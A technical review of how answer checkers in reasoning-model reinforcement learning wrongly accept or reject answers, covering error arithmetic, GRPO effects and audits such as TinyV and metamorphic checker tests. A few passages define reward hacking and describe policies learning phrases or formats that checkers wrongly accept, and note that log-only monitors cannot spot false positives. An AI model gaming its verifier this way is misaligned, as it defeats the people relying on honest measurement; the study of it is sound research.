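# How Often Answer Verifiers Are Wrong in Reasoning Training: Measured False Positives and False Negatives

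## What an answer verifier does and how its errors are counted

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models to reason. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely in future. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The method appeals largely because it saves the cost of grading attempts by hand. However, the training depends on the computer's check, which is sometimes wrong.

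A verifier decides whether a response earns the reward. In mathematics it is usually a rule-based checker, a program that extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with a stored reference answer by string, numeric or symbolic rules. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether the answer matches the reference. Engineers sometimes combine the two into a hybrid verifier, in which the model rechecks the answers the program rejects. Programming problems have many correct solutions, so their verifier is a test suite, which runs the submitted code on chosen inputs. All of these can reject a correct response (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Researchers have measured both errors many times, but they often divide the same counts by different totals, so the resulting percentages are less comparable than they look.

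### One round of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each response it generates during training a rollout. In each round, the policy generates a group of rollouts, perhaps eight, for one problem, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. The verifier extracts each rollout's final answer, compares it with the reference, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the rest of its group. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

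The usual algorithm in this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, it computes the advantage of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / (std(r₁, …, rₙ) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation and ε a tiny constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Suppose the verifier accepts two rollouts out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier rejects all eight, the mean is 0, every numerator is 0, and the update contains nothing. The same happens if it accepts all eight, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. GRPO learns from differences within a group, and a group with identical rewards has none. DAPO, a later variant, simply discards such groups, as Gupta and Joshi note.

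A single error can therefore have a large effect on training. If the policy solves a hard problem once in eight attempts and the checker rejects that correct rollout, all eight rewards are the same and the problem drops out of training, even though it is the kind of problem the policy can learn from. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the checker accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each correct rollout when there were two, and the update makes a wrong answer more likely. Likewise, if all eight rollouts on an easy problem are correct and the checker rejects one, that correct response gets an advantage of about −2.65.

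### Checking 0.5 against 1/2

A rollout may arrive at 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, which is the same number. Whether it earns its reward depends on three steps, each of which can fail: extraction, normalisation and comparison. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) distinguishes these steps in an audit of four checker configurations.

Extraction means finding the answer in what may be several pages of reasoning. Many training set-ups require the policy to put the answer in a box, using the LaTeX command \boxed{}, and check only there. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows this practice. A rollout that ends with "so the probability is 0.5" but has no box scores 0 because no answer is extracted. Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, is more permissive. According to its documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, it tries a ranked list of text patterns, from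 the most specific answer format to the loosest, gives priority to matches near the end of the response, and by default returns the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression. It can therefore find the unboxed 0.5, but it can also extract the wrong number. If the rollout goes on to mention that 20 coin tosses would confirm the result, a loose pattern may pick up the 20.

Normalisation removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and commands that only change the size of a symbol. It can miss trivial differences. Xin found that two configurations of Math-Verify accept the LaTeX fraction for one half but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop.

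A checker can compare answers as strings, numbers, or symbolic expressions. A string comparison rejects a rollout that gives 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, because the characters differ. A numeric comparison evaluates both to 0.5 and accepts it. But numeric comparison needs a tolerance for rounding, which lets some wrong answers through. At a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, the setting in one of the checkers that Xin tested, 0.50004 also passes for 1/2. A symbolic comparison converts both answers into expressions in a computer algebra system, usually the Python library SymPy, and tests whether they are equal. This handles harder cases, such as √2/2 and 1/√2, if the conversion works. Sometimes it crashes or times out, and the checker returns no verdict. Xin counts these cases separately from rejections, since a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would otherwise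 appear to have a false positive rate of zero. If the training code gives a missing verdict a reward of 0, however, it has the same effect on the policy as a rejection.

The comparison a training run uses can depend on which packages are installed. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, has a reward parser for competition mathematics that compares answers symbolically if the Math-Verify package is installed. Otherwise, it strips whitespace and compares them as strings. The rollout with 0.5 should therefore earn 1 with Math-Verify installed and 0 without it. Xin measured this kind of error on 1,725 pairs of fractions and their decimal forms. A string normaliser descended from the DeepSeek-Math project rejected 25.4% of the pairs, and Math-Verify rejected 19.1% when it read only plain expressions.

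Even if all three steps work correctly, the reward can be wrong because the reference answer is wrong. For example, if the correct answer were 0.5 but the stored reference were 1/3, the checker would reject a correct response.

### One table, many percentages

Every measure of verifier error comes from a two-by-two table that counts responses by whether they are correct and whether the verifier accepts them. Suppose a verifier grades 1,000 responses, 700 of which are correct. If it rejects 98 of the correct responses and accepts 3 of the wrong ones, it has made 98 false negative errors and 3 false positive errors.

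| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 602 | 98 | 700 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Total | 605 | 395 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, here 98 of 700, or 14%. Many papers report its complement, recall, which is 86%. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, here 3 of 300, or 1%. Both rates use row totals as denominators, while the next two measures use column totals. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 602 of 605, or 99.5%. The correct share of rejections is the share of rejected responses that are correct, here 98 of 395, or 24.8%. False negatives can also be given as a share of all responses, here 9.8%.

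Youden's index, or J, is one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate, which is 0.85 in this case. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts correct and incorrect responses at the same rate has a J of 0 and provides no information about correctness. A negative J means the verifier accepts incorrect responses at a higher rate than correct ones.

For one checker on one batch of responses, wrongful rejections make up 14% of correct responses, 24.8% of all rejections, or 9.8% of all responses. The error counts also depend on how many responses in the batch are correct. If the same checker, with the same two error rates, graded 1,000 responses of which only 100 were correct, it would reject 14 correct responses and accept 9 wrong ones.

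| Measure | Divides by | 700 of 1,000 correct | 100 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | correct responses | 14% | 14% |
| False positive rate | incorrect responses | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | accepted responses | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Correct share of rejections | rejected responses | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| False negatives among all responses | all responses | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| Accuracy (verdicts that are right) | all responses | 89.9% | 97.7% |
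| J | (combines the two rates) | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The checker is the same in the last column, but its precision is nine points lower, the share of its rejected responses that are correct is close to zero, and its accuracy is higher, because there are more wrong answers and they are easy to reject. Published figures with different denominators cannot be compared directly, and even figures with the same denominator can mislead if it is a column total and the two studies used models of different strength. The share of rejected responses that are correct is especially easy to misinterpret. Suppose a checker has no false positives and a quarter of the responses it rejects are correct. Its false negative rate is 33% if half of all responses are correct, but under 4% if nine in ten are. Converting one number to the other therefore requires knowing the share of all responses that are correct. Xu and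 colleagues report a figure of 38.5%, which is a share of rejections, but they describe it in their abstract as a share of responses, and Xin later refers to it, by way of another paper, as a false negative rate.

The same arithmetic applies within a training run. As the policy improves, a larger share of its rollouts is correct, so a larger share of the rejected rollouts is also correct, even if the verifier's false positive and false negative rates stay the same.

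### Why J matters for learning

J might look like one summary among several, but it follows from the arithmetic of the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a noisy channel. The true reward r* enters it, 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The channel flips a true 1 to 0 with a probability equal to the false negative rate (FNR) and a true 0 to 1 with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR), and the policy receives the result, r. A correct response therefore earns 1 − FNR on average and an incorrect one FPR. A single line covers both cases:

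E[r | r*] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) · r* = FPR + J · r*

Let p be the share of the policy's responses to a given problem that are correct. The average reward for that problem is FPR + J · p. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which cancels the FPR term. The expected signal is then J · (1 − p) for a correct response and −J · p for an incorrect one, compared with 1 − p and −p under a perfect verifier. Random errors therefore scale the expected signal by J without changing its sign. With the checker in the worked example, 85% of the signal remains. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result in *Noise-corrected GRPO* for the gradient of Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

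Ordinary GRPO does divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors change along with the mean. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the factor then becomes J · σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. For rewards of 0 and 1, σ² is p(1 − p) and σ̃² is q(1 − q), where q = FPR + J · p is the acceptance rate. At the error rates of the example, the factor is 0.80 for a problem that the policy solves 70% of the time and 0.87 for one that it solves 10% of the time. It drops to 0.48 at a 95% success rate, where most rejections are mistakes, and to 0.63 at a 1% success rate, where accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted right ones. The factor never exceeds 1 and stays positive as long as J does, so the expected update still favours correct answers on every problem. However, the relative weight of the problems shifts, and the two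 kinds of error no longer have equal effects, as they do in J. If the rates are exchanged, so that the checker wrongly accepts 14% and wrongly rejects 1%, J remains 0.85, but the factor for the problem with a 10% success rate falls from 0.87 to 0.61. The division also means that any correction that only rescales and shifts the reward beforehand cancels out, which matters for attempts to correct the reward with known error rates.

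Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow an idealised policy through a whole run of GRPO and conclude that the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is positive, the probability of wrong answers shrinks towards zero and noise affects only how long this takes. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if it is negative wrong answers come to dominate. El Mansouri and colleagues find instead that noisy rewards lead to a strictly lower final accuracy even when J is positive. The results differ because El Mansouri and colleagues include a penalty that ties the policy to its starting point, as many training recipes do. Noise weakens the reward while the strength of the penalty stays fixed, so the penalty has more influence on the policy. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the full recovery that Rad and colleagues derive applies to training without such a penalty. A positive J therefore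 guarantees improvement over the starting point, but it does not in general guarantee that verifier errors only slow training.

### Random and systematic errors

All of this assumes that errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define an error as random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. The two error rates then stay constant throughout training. An error is systematic if its chance also depends on something else about the problem or the response, such as the answer's format, a keyword, or how close a wrong number is to the right one.

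A rule-based checker's errors are deterministic. If it rejects 0.5 against a reference of 1/2 once, it will do so every time, in every rollout of the group. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers differ from their model in this way, and treat their two error rates as effective averages. These averages can hide problems on which the checker always fails. Suppose a checker is perfect on most problems but cannot parse the reference answer for one in ten, and so rejects every response to those problems. Its average J is still high, but on the affected problems the false negative rate is 100% and J is 0. Every response in a group gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from these problems, however long training lasts. If the reference answer is wrong, J can even be negative, because the checker rejects all correct responses and accepts any wrong ones that match the reference.

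Those errors depend on the problem, so the policy can do little about them. Other errors depend on the response, and their rates change as training changes the policy's responses. If a checker rejects correct answers in some format, the policy gets more reward by abandoning that format, and the false negative rate falls. If a checker accepts wrong answers that contain some phrase, the policy gets more reward by producing the phrase, and the false positive rate rises. In both cases, the rates measured before training describe a distribution of responses that the policy no longer produces. J therefore does not capture systematic errors. Egashira and colleagues built false positives into a verifier for arithmetic and found that one pattern made the policy's performance collapse, while another, with a strictly higher error rate, only stopped it from improving further.

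Reward hacking occurs when the training reward rises because the policy exploits the verifier's errors rather than because its answers improve. Detecting it requires scoring the same rollouts with a more trusted judge, whose score is called the oracle reward. The usual sign of reward hacking is that the oracle reward stalls or falls while the training reward rises.

### How auditors establish the truth

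Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training logs cannot replace the trusted judge for finding false positives, at least without other information about correctness. They compare two situations with the same verifier, one in which everything it accepts is correct and one in which some of it is wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and produces the same responses with the same probabilities. A monitor that reads only the logs therefore cannot tell the situations apart, no matter how much the logs record. The proof assumes a verifier without false negatives, but the reasoning seems to carry over to rejected responses, because the logs contain the verdict but not whether it was right. Auditors have obtained that information in three ways.

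The oldest method is to ask people. *MARIO Eval* (2024), which presents a toolkit for grading mathematical answers, used two hand-annotated datasets to compare its checker with earlier ones. Human labels are independent of the software under test, but they are slow to produce, and small samples give imprecise estimates of how often rare errors occur. The 3 false positives among 300 wrong answers in the worked example would give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. People also miss equivalences between complicated expressions, presumably in the same cases where programs make mistakes.

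Auditing a verifier with a stronger language model scales better than checking every response by hand. Xu and colleagues gave the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected to two models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini-high, and counted a response as correct only if both marked it correct. They then reviewed 200 of the approved responses by hand and found one mistake, which is good evidence that the models seldom accept a wrong answer. The review did not measure how often they reject a correct one, because it covered only responses that both had approved. Two models are also a weaker safeguard than two independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding by Kohli that nine leading models share so many errors that together they amount to about two independent votes. An audit will also miss any weakness that the auditing model shares with the verifier.

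Xin constructs answers already known to be right or wrong, so no judge is needed. If the checker rejects a reference answer that has been rewritten without changing its meaning, say by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, that is a false negative, and if it accepts one whose meaning has been changed, say by adding 1, that is a false positive. The resulting percentages describe the rewritings and not any model's behaviour. A checker that fails on every answer with a trailing full stop does little harm to a policy that never writes one, and Xin states that real outputs do not contain the variants in equal proportions. The method also misses wrong references, since a faithful rewriting of a wrong answer still matches it.

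None of these procedures settles what should count as correct. Cai and colleagues give the rejection of 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3 as a typical false negative, but a teacher who had asked for lowest terms would call the rejection correct. Xin deals with such cases by listing what each checker claims to handle and scoring it only on those cases, but concedes that the list is a matter of judgement. Gupta and Joshi take the problem further, arguing that if the aim is valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, and a checker that looks only at final answers will make this error every time.

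## Correct answers among 226,000 rejections in Big-Math

Xu and colleagues measured how often a rule-based checker rejects correct answers to ordinary training problems, and trained a small model to recover those answers. For each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems with stored reference answers, they sampled four responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. They graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker widely used in reinforcement learning software, which recognises exact matches and some equivalent LaTeX expressions.

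They kept only the responses that Prime Verifier rejected even though they contained a boxed answer. This left 226,000 responses to 95,000 different problems, all rejected because of how the answers were compared rather than because of a missing box. The two annotating models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini-high, both marked the answer correct in the same 87,000 responses (38.5%). Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct response on 40,000 of the 95,000 problems (42.1%).

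The two models received the problem, the reference answer and the final answer, but not the reasoning behind it. They were instructed to look for false negatives, and all four worked examples showed correct answers, which could have biased them towards approval. The manual check found one mistake in 200, which suggests that this bias was very small. That result is compatible with an error rate of at most about 2.8% at 95% confidence. Requiring both models to agree has the opposite effect, because a correct response is not counted if either model fails to recognise it. The figure of 87,000 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

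### From a share of rejections to an error rate

The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, not of all responses, despite the wording of the abstract. Cai and colleagues correctly describe it in their text as a share of responses flagged as incorrect, but in the caption of their first figure they give 38% as the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report it as a share of rejected responses.

The difference is large. Four responses to each of some 250,000 problems make about a million, so the 87,000 false negatives are under 9% of all responses. Xu and colleagues do not report the false negative rate itself, but arithmetic on their counts gives a floor for it. If 226,000 responses out of a million failed, Prime Verifier accepted at most 774,000. Even if every one of those was correct, the false negative rate would be

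87,000 / (87,000 + 774,000) ≈ 10%

The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the 774,000 includes responses without a box, which Prime Verifier did not accept, and any wrong answers that it let through. If one response in five had no box, the rate among boxed responses would be about 13%. This is an estimate from published totals, not a measurement, and it applies to one checker and one model on one collection of problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar average false negative rate of 8% (a recall of 0.92) for three other rule-based set-ups, tested on responses from the same DeepSeek model and its 32-billion-parameter version.

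A rate near 10% is compatible with 38.5% of the rejected answers being correct, because the DeepSeek model is strong and few of its responses are wrong.

### What Prime Verifier failed to recognise

Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives into seven classes with 31 subclasses. Grok-3-mini-high assigned each affected problem one main class, so a problem with four false negatives counts once. Language differences were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation.

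| Class | Reference answer | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2,3) | (1;2;3) |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

The language class covers any case where the reference or the response contains ordinary words. A rule-based checker cannot identify "1,3" and "1 and 3" as the same two solutions unless a programmer has anticipated the word "and". Formatting errors are often more trivial. One pair in the taxonomy differs only in a plus sign before an infinity symbol, and another only in whether the fraction uses the LaTeX command \frac or its larger variant \dfrac. The notation class covers forms that a mathematician would treat as interchangeable, such as an interval and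 an inequality, or ±√19 and the two roots written separately.

Some of the rarer subclasses are less clearly false negatives. The taxonomy includes 85.71 against a reference of 600/7, which a teacher who had asked for an exact value would mark wrong, and 1.3% against a reference of 1.27%. A stricter rounding rule would give fewer than 87,000 false negatives, but it would not affect the most common classes.

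The false negatives are concentrated on certain problems. Each affected problem has an average of about 2.2 false negatives among its four responses. The same number of errors spread randomly across responses would have affected roughly 30% of all the problems in the collection, mostly once each, but the actual errors affected 16%. This concentration would be expected if the reference answer is often the cause. In CN_K12, a set of Chinese school problems within Big-Math, more than half of the rejected responses were correct. One of its problems asks for the rents of two kinds of hotel room, and the reference answer is a full sentence giving 240 yuan for one and 210 for the other. Prime Verifier rejected a boxed answer with both amounts, correctly labelled. It would presumably reject almost any correct response to that problem, so the problem would drop out of training.

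### False negatives during training

To see how such errors affect training, Xu and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using GRPO on 5,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and 12 passes through the data. Prime Verifier supplied the rewards. Afterwards, the two annotating models judged the same rollouts so the researchers could compare the rewards the policy received with those it should have received.

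On average throughout training, about 20% of all rollouts were false negatives, so the false negative rate was at least 20%, and higher if any rollouts were really wrong. This is well above the audit's lower bound of 10%, but the choice of problems explains at least part of the difference. Xu and colleagues picked problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved at most 20% of the time and that the DeepSeek model passed in only one of four attempts. When a strong model passes once in four attempts, either the problem is hard or the checker is rejecting correct answers, so selecting problems that look hard also selects problems prone to false negatives. Many training recipes use a similar filter and risk the same effect, while the 20% figure may not hold for data selected differently.

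By the end of training, 46.7% of the problems had produced at least one false negative for Qwen2.5-7B, and 50.5% had for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise in these shares during training to the policy exploring answer formats that the checker does not recognize. They may be right, but the rise alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because a cumulative share cannot fall.

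The more informative measure is prompt efficiency, the share of problems in a batch whose rollouts are neither all accepted nor all rejected:

prompt efficiency = 1 − share with no accepted rollout − share with all rollouts accepted

GRPO can learn only from these problems. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked no rollout correct for 50% of the problems, while the annotating models marked none correct for only 35%. Three in ten of the problems for which the verifier accepted no rollout had therefore produced a correct answer that earned the policy no reward. The gap in prompt efficiency narrowed later in training, presumably because an improving policy solves each problem more often and the verifier accepts at least one of its correct rollouts.

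Prompt efficiency also leaves out some of the damage, because it counts a group as useful whenever its rewards differ, even if the only reason is that the checker rejected a correct rollout.

Xu and colleagues add a theorem to support the claim that false negatives slow learning. They define the learnability of training step k as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy before the step and the policy after it, which measures how far the update moved the policy's probabilities:

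Dₖ = KL(πₖ₋₁ ‖ πₖ)

They then compare a clean run, trained on true rewards, with a noisy run, whose rewards contain false negatives. Let Pₖ be the probability of success at step k, as measured by each run's own reward. Their theorem is that Dₖ is larger in the clean run at every step if three conditions hold: Pₖ is always higher in the clean run than in the noisy one, it rises at every step of the clean run, and it never doubles in a single step. They present the first condition as a lemma that follows from the definition of a false negative. That is plausible for a single policy scored in two ways, but less obvious for two policies that have trained separately for many steps.

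The proof also requires the success probabilities of the clean and noisy runs to differ by the same amount at steps k − 1 and k, a condition the theorem does not mention. It relies on this when it subtracts the same amount from both of the clean run's probabilities to get the noisy run's. But under this condition both runs gain the same success probability in that step, so the proof cannot show that the noisy run improves more slowly. A smaller problem is that the proof drops the second-derivative terms from one line to the next without justification. Finally, a large divergence shows that the policy moved far, but not necessarily towards better answers. The scaling of the reward signal by J, derived earlier, is a firmer basis for the same conclusion.

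### TinyV, a second opinion on rejections

The two annotating models are too slow and expensive to judge every rejected rollout during training, so Xu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, TinyV, to imitate them. TinyV is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the problem, the reference answer and the response's final answer, and outputs only "True" or "False".

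Some of TinyV's training examples came from the audit, with the annotators' verdicts as labels. To widen coverage, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also rewrote reference answers with different LaTeX, notation or numerical form, and the annotators labelled these too. From the resulting 638,000 examples, Xu and colleagues drew 159,000 for training, half labelled "True" and half "False". They used no human labels at this stage, so TinyV can inherit any leniency that the two annotator models share.

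During training, Prime Verifier grades every rollout and TinyV checks only the ones it rejects. This hybrid verifier adds only 6% to the time per training step. A variant called TinyV-Think, which writes an analysis before its verdict, led to similar accuracy but took 53.73 hours to train with, compared with 18.71 for TinyV. The code that Xu and colleagues released can also run TinyV alone, without the rule-based checker. However, unless the name of the data source ends in a particular suffix, the code uses Prime Verifier instead of TinyV, which users may not realize.

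TinyV can overturn a rejection but never an acceptance, so adding it can only lower the pair's false negative rate and raise its false positive rate. Whether it improves the reward depends on the size of the two changes.

### What happened when TinyV supplied the reward

In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the same two base models on 5,000 Big-Math problems, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. For comparison, they also trained using only Prime Verifier on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a dataset whose answers are mostly plain numbers or simple expressions.

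They tested the results on three established benchmarks (MATH500, the AMC competitions of 2023 and 2024, and Olympiad Bench) and on one of their own, HardVerify-Math. It consists of 250 problems with answers that are hard to check: 115 from Olympiad Bench, 10 from the MATH test set and 125 from Big-Math. Prime Verifier rejects at least one correct answer to each problem. In one, the question is whether a stopped clock or a clock that runs a minute slow shows the correct time more often, and the checker rejected "stopped" because the reference answer is a sentence. Other rule-based checkers also do poorly on the set. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) graded 750 responses to its problems with three rule-based set-ups, which recognised 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers while accepting at most 1.6% of the wrong ones. The benchmark helps expose differences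 between verifiers, but the error rates on it are a poor guide to those on a typical dataset.

| Base model | Training problems | Verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH500 | AMC | Olympiad Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | Prime + TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | Prime | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR | Prime | 53.01 | 72.60 | 38.55 | 32.54 | 49.18 |
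| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math | Prime + TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math | Prime | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR | Prime | 55.82 | 78.00 | 56.63 | 36.11 | 56.64 |

In training on the Big-Math problems, TinyV raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from HardVerify-Math, which rose by 10 points. Its scores on the other three benchmarks rose by an average of 0.2 points, with a small loss on AMC. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math and 4.8 on AMC but lost one point on Olympiad Bench. The AMC scores fit a set of 83 questions, so Qwen2.5-7B's loss there is one question and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain is four. Both models gained one point on MATH500, which is five of its 500 questions.

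Differences of this size could easily be noise. Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. This makes each score reproducible, but it gives only one answer per question and doesn't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated. The table has one figure per configuration and no spread across runs. On HardVerify-Math, the standard error of the difference between two models is about four points if their results are treated as independent, so the 10-point gain is fairly convincing and the 6.4-point gain is suggestive. The training curves, where the TinyV run was ahead for most of the way, and a comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B provide some further support. TinyV also beat Math-Verify in that comparison, so the benefit is not just due to Prime Verifier being a poor checker.

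The grading method also affects the benchmark scores, in opposite directions. Prime Verifier graded MATH500, AMC and Olympiad Bench. Training on Prime Verifier's rewards encourages a policy to write answers in a form that Prime Verifier accepts, and training with TinyV does this less. Some of the correct answers that TinyV taught the policy to give may therefore have been marked wrong, so these three columns probably understate TinyV's benefit. Language models graded HardVerify-Math, which avoids the format problem, but TinyV also learned its verdicts from language models. If the graders wrongly accept the same kinds of answers as those models, a policy could score well by giving answers that only look equivalent to the reference. Human grading of the 250 problems would have settled this with little effort.

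The training problems also favoured TinyV, because Xu and colleagues chose ones on which Prime Verifier had already produced false negatives. This left an unusually large number of correct answers to recover. The DeepScaleR rows show that the choice of problems also affects scores by itself. With Prime Verifier still as the checker, switching from DeepScaleR to Big-Math raised the HardVerify-Math score by 5.6 points for one model and 6.8 for the other, about as much as TinyV then added for the mathematical model. Some of the benefit of a better verifier may therefore come from letting engineers train on problems they would otherwise have had to discard.

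As Gupta and Joshi point out, Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's false positive rate. This is the most serious omission, and how much it matters depends on how many of the rejections are mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if TinyV approved 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 rejections with the mix found in the audit, it would approve 346 correct answers and 31 wrong ones. But if only 20 of the 1,000 were correct, as might happen with simple numerical answers, it would approve 18 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so most of the answers it rewarded would be wrong. TinyV's training set, in which half of all examples are correct, could make this worse by making it too likely to approve answers when few rejections are mistakes.

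An independent test is consistent with that concern. Cai and colleagues trained four models on DeepScaleR, using a rule-based checker either alone or with TinyV rejudging rejected answers, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks over five random seeds. Adding TinyV lowered the average from 31.6 to 30.1 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 15.9 to 14.1 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 41.1 to 39.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average rose only for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from 50.8 to 51.2, which is within the reported spread. The test used different problems and a different rule-based checker, so it is not a direct replication. TinyV may also have rejudged few of the rejected answers. Cai and colleagues send it only a sample of the rejections when they estimate error rates, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi, and they seem to have done the same here. A small sample would explain a small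 gain, but not a loss. False positives on easily checked problems would explain a loss, although Cai and colleagues did not measure them either.

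## Checkers tested on rewritten answers known to be correct

Xin's audit, published in September 2026, runs each checker on reference answers rewritten so that the right verdict is known. It therefore doesn't need a judge, whereas Xu and colleagues relied on two language models to decide which rejected answers were correct. Their figures also cover only one checker on one model's output, while Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Software engineers call Xin's approach metamorphic testing. Researchers usually use it to test models by altering their inputs, but Xin used it to test the checkers.

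### How Xin made and scored the rewrites

The audit used 4,990 different reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from Big-Math and two older collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers, too few to test.

The 43 transformations fall into 14 groups, including whitespace and punctuation, fractions and decimals, square roots, and unreduced fractions. Some transformations preserve the meaning, and others change it, for example by adding 1 to a number. A third kind puts the answer in a box, attaches a unit or adds the words "The answer is". Whether a checker should accept this third kind depends on the checker's purpose, so Xin reports those results without counting rejections as errors.

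Meaning-preserving rewrites likewise count only for checkers documented as handling the rewritten form. This is a fair way to look for bugs, but it is less suitable for predicting what happens in training, because the policy loses its reward when the checker rejects a correct answer, even if the form is documented as unsupported.

Two of the four configurations use Math-Verify, one set to parse only LaTeX and the other only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third is a string normaliser derived from DeepSeek-Math, which converts both answers to a standard form and compares the resulting strings. The fourth is a symbolic cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numeric comparison with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, and finally a symbolic comparison in SymPy.

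### Acceptance from 53.8% to 95.2%

| Configuration | Pairs scored | Accepted, of pairs scored | Accepted, of all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Symbolic cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The scoring rule removes different pairs for different checkers, so the range from 53.8% to 95.2% is based on different inputs, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The last column includes the removed pairs, using Xin's counts of how each checker handled the forms it does not claim to support. The string normaliser no longer ranks first, because it rejected all 2,696 pairs that the rule had removed from its score. The gap between the best and worst configurations grows slightly, to about 46 points.

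The two Math-Verify settings disagree on 49.9% of the pairs, so a library's name is not enough to identify a verifier. Xin reasonably recommends that papers also report the version and extraction settings. But by the published counts, at least 45% of the disagreements involve forms that the plain-expression setting is not meant to handle, so much of the disagreement comes from giving that setting LaTeX.

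Engineers also have little reason to use either setting alone on a model's responses. Xin labels the LaTeX setting the library default, but according to the documentation of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the parser uses both by default. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers for training, also applies both to the response. Xin did not test the combination, but if it accepted every pair that either setting accepts, it would pass about 86% of them, close to the string normaliser and the cascade.

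### Full stops and line breaks

Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% in its plain-expression setting. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings, not the difficulty of parsing mathematics, and that most of this problem is easy to fix.

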